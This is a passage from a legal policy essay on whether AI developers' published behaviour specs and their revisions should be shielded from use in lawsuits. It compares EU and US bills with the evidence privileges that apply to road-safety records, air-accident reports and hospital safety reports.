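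The code does not specify how detailed the spec must be. Chan argues that the spec must include every detail that could significantly affect systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, because its purpose is to help the AI Office judge whether a developer is adequately reducing those risks. For example, a rule against helping people obtain chemical weapons should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them. On this reading, a developer could leave out rules about tone. It is less clear whether the developer would have to include rules on delusions or emotional reliance, since that depends on whether the harm is widespread enough to be systemic.

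The public may never see this spec. The developer can send its report through a secure channel and must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. When the developer updates the report, it must add a changelog explaining how and why the report changed. The AI Office normally gets access within five business days, but the public has no right to the changelog.

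| Law | Does it cover a behavior spec? | Who receives changes and reasons? | Does it limit use in civil suits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, only a catastrophic-risk framework | The public | No |
| RAISE Act | No, only a catastrophic-risk framework | The public | No |
| EU Code | Yes, where it bears on systemic risk | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | No |

Two of the code's recitals, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, offer developers some reassurance. One states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the other that the AI Office will treat submissions as confidential under the AI Act. The first resembles the Australian limit on inferences from later precautions, but a recital in a voluntary code does not bind a national court. The second restricts officials, so a claimant could still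 use the new EU liability directive to ask a court to order the developer to disclose its own copy of a submission.

An incident report could be especially useful to her. If a model's involvement led to someone's death, the developer has ten days to send an initial report that includes what it has done or plans to do in response. The final report must also analyze the root cause. The European Commission requires developers to record both the fault and the fix soon after an injury, but it has no rule that keeps either out of a civil case.

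### How compulsion changes the developer's choice

A duty to publish changes prevents a developer from revising a rule in private, but the developer can still leave the rule unchanged. In the earlier example of a developer facing ten lawsuits, a revision that averted $4.5 million in future liability was worth making only in private. If a law like SB 53 covered specs, that developer would not make the revision.

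The penalties might also be too small to make every developer comply. In the example, secrecy saved the developer $1 million. If the state had an 80% chance of discovering a hidden revision and imposed SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, the expected fine would be $800,000. New York's maximum for a repeat violation would raise it to $2.4 million. The developer would also risk punitive damages in private suits and further fines for false statements, so the expected cost of hiding the revision would probably exceed the savings even in California.

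A duty to justify each revision creates a more specific problem, because the explanation is the part Rule 407 protects least. A developer could respond with a sentence such as "We updated this section to reflect current best practices," and regulators would then have to decide whether that counts as a justification.

If the law requires every large company to publish a changelog, jurors have less reason to treat one company's changelog as an admission of fault.

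### Bills that would require or reward a published spec

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, drafted a federal law that would extend the duty to specs themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require a public spec from any developer whose language model is designed mainly for children. It would also cover developers with at least 25 million monthly users if minors might foreseeably use their products. Developers would have to keep a public archive of every earlier version and a changelog that explains each substantive change and gives the date it took effect. An annex would describe the measures that protect minors, including those meant to keep the model from helping with self-harm, and the evidence from testing.

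This would give families like the Raines an official version of the history their lawyers pieced together from OpenAI's websites. Ball includes no protection against its use in civil suits, which fits his stated view that tort law should govern AI. The Federal Trade Commission would treat a missing or inadequate spec as an unfair or deceptive practice.

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is the closest thing to a safe harbor for published specs. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for certain errors if the developer published its model specification and a technical description of the model, and kept both up to date. The bill's definition of a specification includes "any constitution or analogous guiding document" used in training and the instructions given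 to people who rate a model's answers. Developers seldom publish those instructions in full.

The immunity would apply only when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the model to serve a client, and it would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. It would not have affected the Raines' suit. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from the Office of Senator Lummis, argues that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use the developers' tools responsibly. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

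The bill's update rule is still worth considering as a template. A developer would have 30 days to revise its published documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure in the model. It would lose its immunity if it missed the deadline and the delay caused a later injury. This would give developers a strong reason to publish what they found. But the deadline for a new failure starts only when the developer discovers it, so the bill would also reward developers for not looking for failures.

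The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would give developers a safe harbor from liability for harms such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol need not include a behavior spec, and a vague protocol would be easier to follow. The bill went to a Senate committee in February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

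Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261. SB 3261 would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and would make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

None of these bills would exclude a revision from evidence. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, offered state legislatures a model bill that would not exclude one either. The bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would define advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It has no safe harbor and no provision on later safety measures or a company's published policies. Under it, complying with a regulation or a voluntary standard would not by itself defeat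 a claim.

The bill could still change how courts treat revisions, because it leaves each state's evidence rules in place. If California adopted it, OpenAI could no longer argue in new cases that ChatGPT is a service. Strict liability claims would go ahead, and under *Ault* plaintiffs could use later revisions to prove a defect. The bill would not have that effect in Minnesota, where the evidence rule excludes later measures from every kind of product claim.

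Tsalidis would also require developers to keep records for six years, including test results, incident reports and evidence of their safeguards. If records were missing, a court could infer that they would have hurt the developer's case. The bill lists refusal behavior among the safeguards, so a careful developer would keep every version of its spec, published or not. The requirement would make keeping a spec secret less useful, but it wouldn't give any added protection to developers who publish.

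### Roads, air accidents and hospitals

Congress has sometimes protected safety records from lawsuits. Its clearest attempt to fix a disincentive like the one facing AI developers concerns roads. Since the 1970s the federal government has paid states to find and repair dangerous places on their roads, which requires states to survey and rank those places. States worried that anyone hurt before a repair would use the rankings against them. Congress responded in 1987 with what is now section 409 of title 23 of the US Code. Under this law, a plaintiff suing over an accident at a listed location cannot obtain the reports, surveys, lists and data that agencies compile for these programs in discovery or use them at trial.

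The US Supreme Court explained the limits of this protection in Pierce County v. Guillen (2003). Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a 1996 collision at an intersection in Washington State. Pierce County had already asked for federal money to improve the intersection and been turned down, and its second request succeeded three weeks after her death. Her family wanted the county's records of earlier accidents at the intersection.

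The court held that section 409 protects material an agency compiles or collects for the federal program, but not material that another agency compiled for its own purposes and still holds. The family could therefore get accident reports from the sheriff, who had written them for law enforcement, but not the copies the public works department had collected for its funding request. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous court, saw no sign that Congress wanted to leave plaintiffs worse off than if the program had never existed.

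He also wrote that Congress could reasonably expect the protection to lead to more diligent data collection and franker discussion of hazards. That expectation was enough to make the law constitutional, but he did not find that the law had worked. No study appears to have measured whether states identified a greater number of dangerous roads after 1987.

The rule for air accidents differs because it protects a public document. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its conclusions, including the probable cause. Section 1154 of title 49 bars the use of any part of a Board report in a suit for damages over the accident. The Board's regulations distinguish that report from its investigators' factual reports, which plaintiffs may use. A jury can therefore learn from a factual report that a bolt was cracked, but must rely on the parties' own experts to explain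 why the plane crashed. Section 1154 also restricts discovery of cockpit recordings beyond what the Board has released.

This rule provides little evidence about whether protection encourages companies to report problems, because airlines must report accidents anyway and the Board can compel evidence. Its main purpose is to keep the Board out of private disputes and let juries decide fault.

Hospitals have more choice about what they report. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of errors and near misses to a patient safety organization, which studies reports from many hospitals. That analysis is privileged, with narrow exceptions, so a patient's lawyer cannot obtain it. The privilege does not cover the medical record or anything the hospital collects or keeps separately from the reporting system.

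Courts have had trouble with records that serve two purposes. In Tibbs v. Bunnell (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the 2005 Act to withhold an incident report that state regulations required it to make. Florida's highest court reached a similar result in Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital (2017). These decisions matter for AI because legislators may want to both compel reports and protect them. A privilege modeled on the 2005 Act might not cover a justification that a law like SB 53 required, so legislators would have to protect it expressly.

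In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organization under the Act, and that nearly all of those hospitals considered it valuable. It is unclear how much the privilege contributed to this participation, because most states already protected hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors, and hospitals may have joined mainly for the feedback.

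### A shield for stricter rules

A legislature could combine parts of these laws into a rule for behavior specs. When a developer publishes a revision that tightens its spec, the rule might bar plaintiffs from using the revision or the published explanation to prove that an earlier version of the model was defective or that the developer was at fault. Revisions that loosen the spec would get no protection. The protected text would be public but inadmissible, like the Board's report. Chat logs, complaints, original test results and internal emails would stay available to plaintiffs, as the sheriff's reports did in *Guillen*.

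Rule 407 already excludes much of this evidence in federal negligence and product cases. The shield would also protect the explanation, and it would apply even if the developer made the change for reasons unrelated to the plaintiff's injury. In California, it would also end the *Ault* exception for these revisions. Congress could probably impose the shield on state courts, as it did with section 409.

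The shield should not cover injuries that happen after the revision, or a developer could publish strict rules and ignore them. But this limit would leave much of the disincentive in place, because a growing company faces its greatest legal risk from future users.

The argument for the shield is strongest for explanations, because if a developer publishes a new rule without the finding behind it, other developers do not learn from the finding. A shield would also make a duty to publish less risky. If the law required publication but barred its use as evidence, the developer in the example would make the revision that averts $4.5 million.

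#### What injured people would lose

The shield disadvantages people who have already been hurt. In the same example, excluding the revision from evidence lowers each of ten plaintiffs' chances of winning from 50% to 40%, so on average one more of them loses. The revision prevents about two injuries, since each injury costs the developer an expected $2 million. That may justify the shield if the developer would not have made the revision without it.

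If the developer would have revised anyway, the plaintiff's loss prevents no injuries. In a hypothetical set of ten revisions, each with ten pending claims, ten plaintiffs would lose their awards because of the shield. It would prevent about 11 injuries if five of the revisions depended on it, but only about two if one did. Nobody knows what proportion of real revisions would depend on the shield, but developers have kept publishing since August 2025, which suggests that the proportion is low for subjects already in court.

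The loss would be smaller if plaintiffs could use the shielded text to find other evidence. For example, a lawyer who read an explanation that mentioned tests from April could ask for those tests. But the shield would then do less to reassure a developer whose test results look worse than its changelog.

#### Telling the two kinds apart

Many revisions are stricter about one risk and looser about another. A new rule telling a model to alert a parent when a teenager mentions suicide, for example, is more cautious about suicide but less so about privacy, and it could endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive. A judge could handle this by considering only the injury in the case. The rule would then count as tightening in a suit over a suicide and as loosening in a suit by the teenager with an abusive parent. Judges applying Rule 407 already have to ask whether a change would have made the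 plaintiff's injury less likely.

The question is harder when the text of a revision doesn't show its effect. The Raines would probably call OpenAI's switch from earlier refusals to safe completion a loosening, while OpenAI could argue that it made users safer. To decide, a judge would need to compare how the model handled similar conversations before and after the change. The developer would have to produce its internal tests to win protection for the published paragraph.

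#### Strategic labels

Developers would have an incentive to present every change as a tightening of the rules. They could also release a looser rule together with five stricter ones and describe the package as a safety update. Judges could ignore the label and look at each change separately, though that would make the hearings longer.

A developer might also put damaging facts into an explanation to keep them out of court. The approach in *Guillen* largely addresses this, because moving a test result into a changelog would not protect the original record. The legislature could add that a developer loses the shield if its explanation is materially false, and that the plaintiff may use a revision as evidence if the developer praises it to the jury.

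If the shield excluded looser rules, developers would also be wary of trying a strict rule that they might later want to withdraw. The legislature could let developers label a rule as a trial and protect a return to the old text, but developers would then label every strict rule a trial.

A narrower law could protect only the published explanations for revisions, whether the revisions tightened or relaxed a rule. Judges would not have to classify revisions, and existing evidence law would still determine whether jurors saw the behavior rules themselves. Plaintiffs would lose less, because they could still use the facts behind an explanation. The law would also encourage developers to explain why they had relaxed a rule, which outsiders particularly need to know. It would do little for a developer that mainly fears its internal email being used against it in court.
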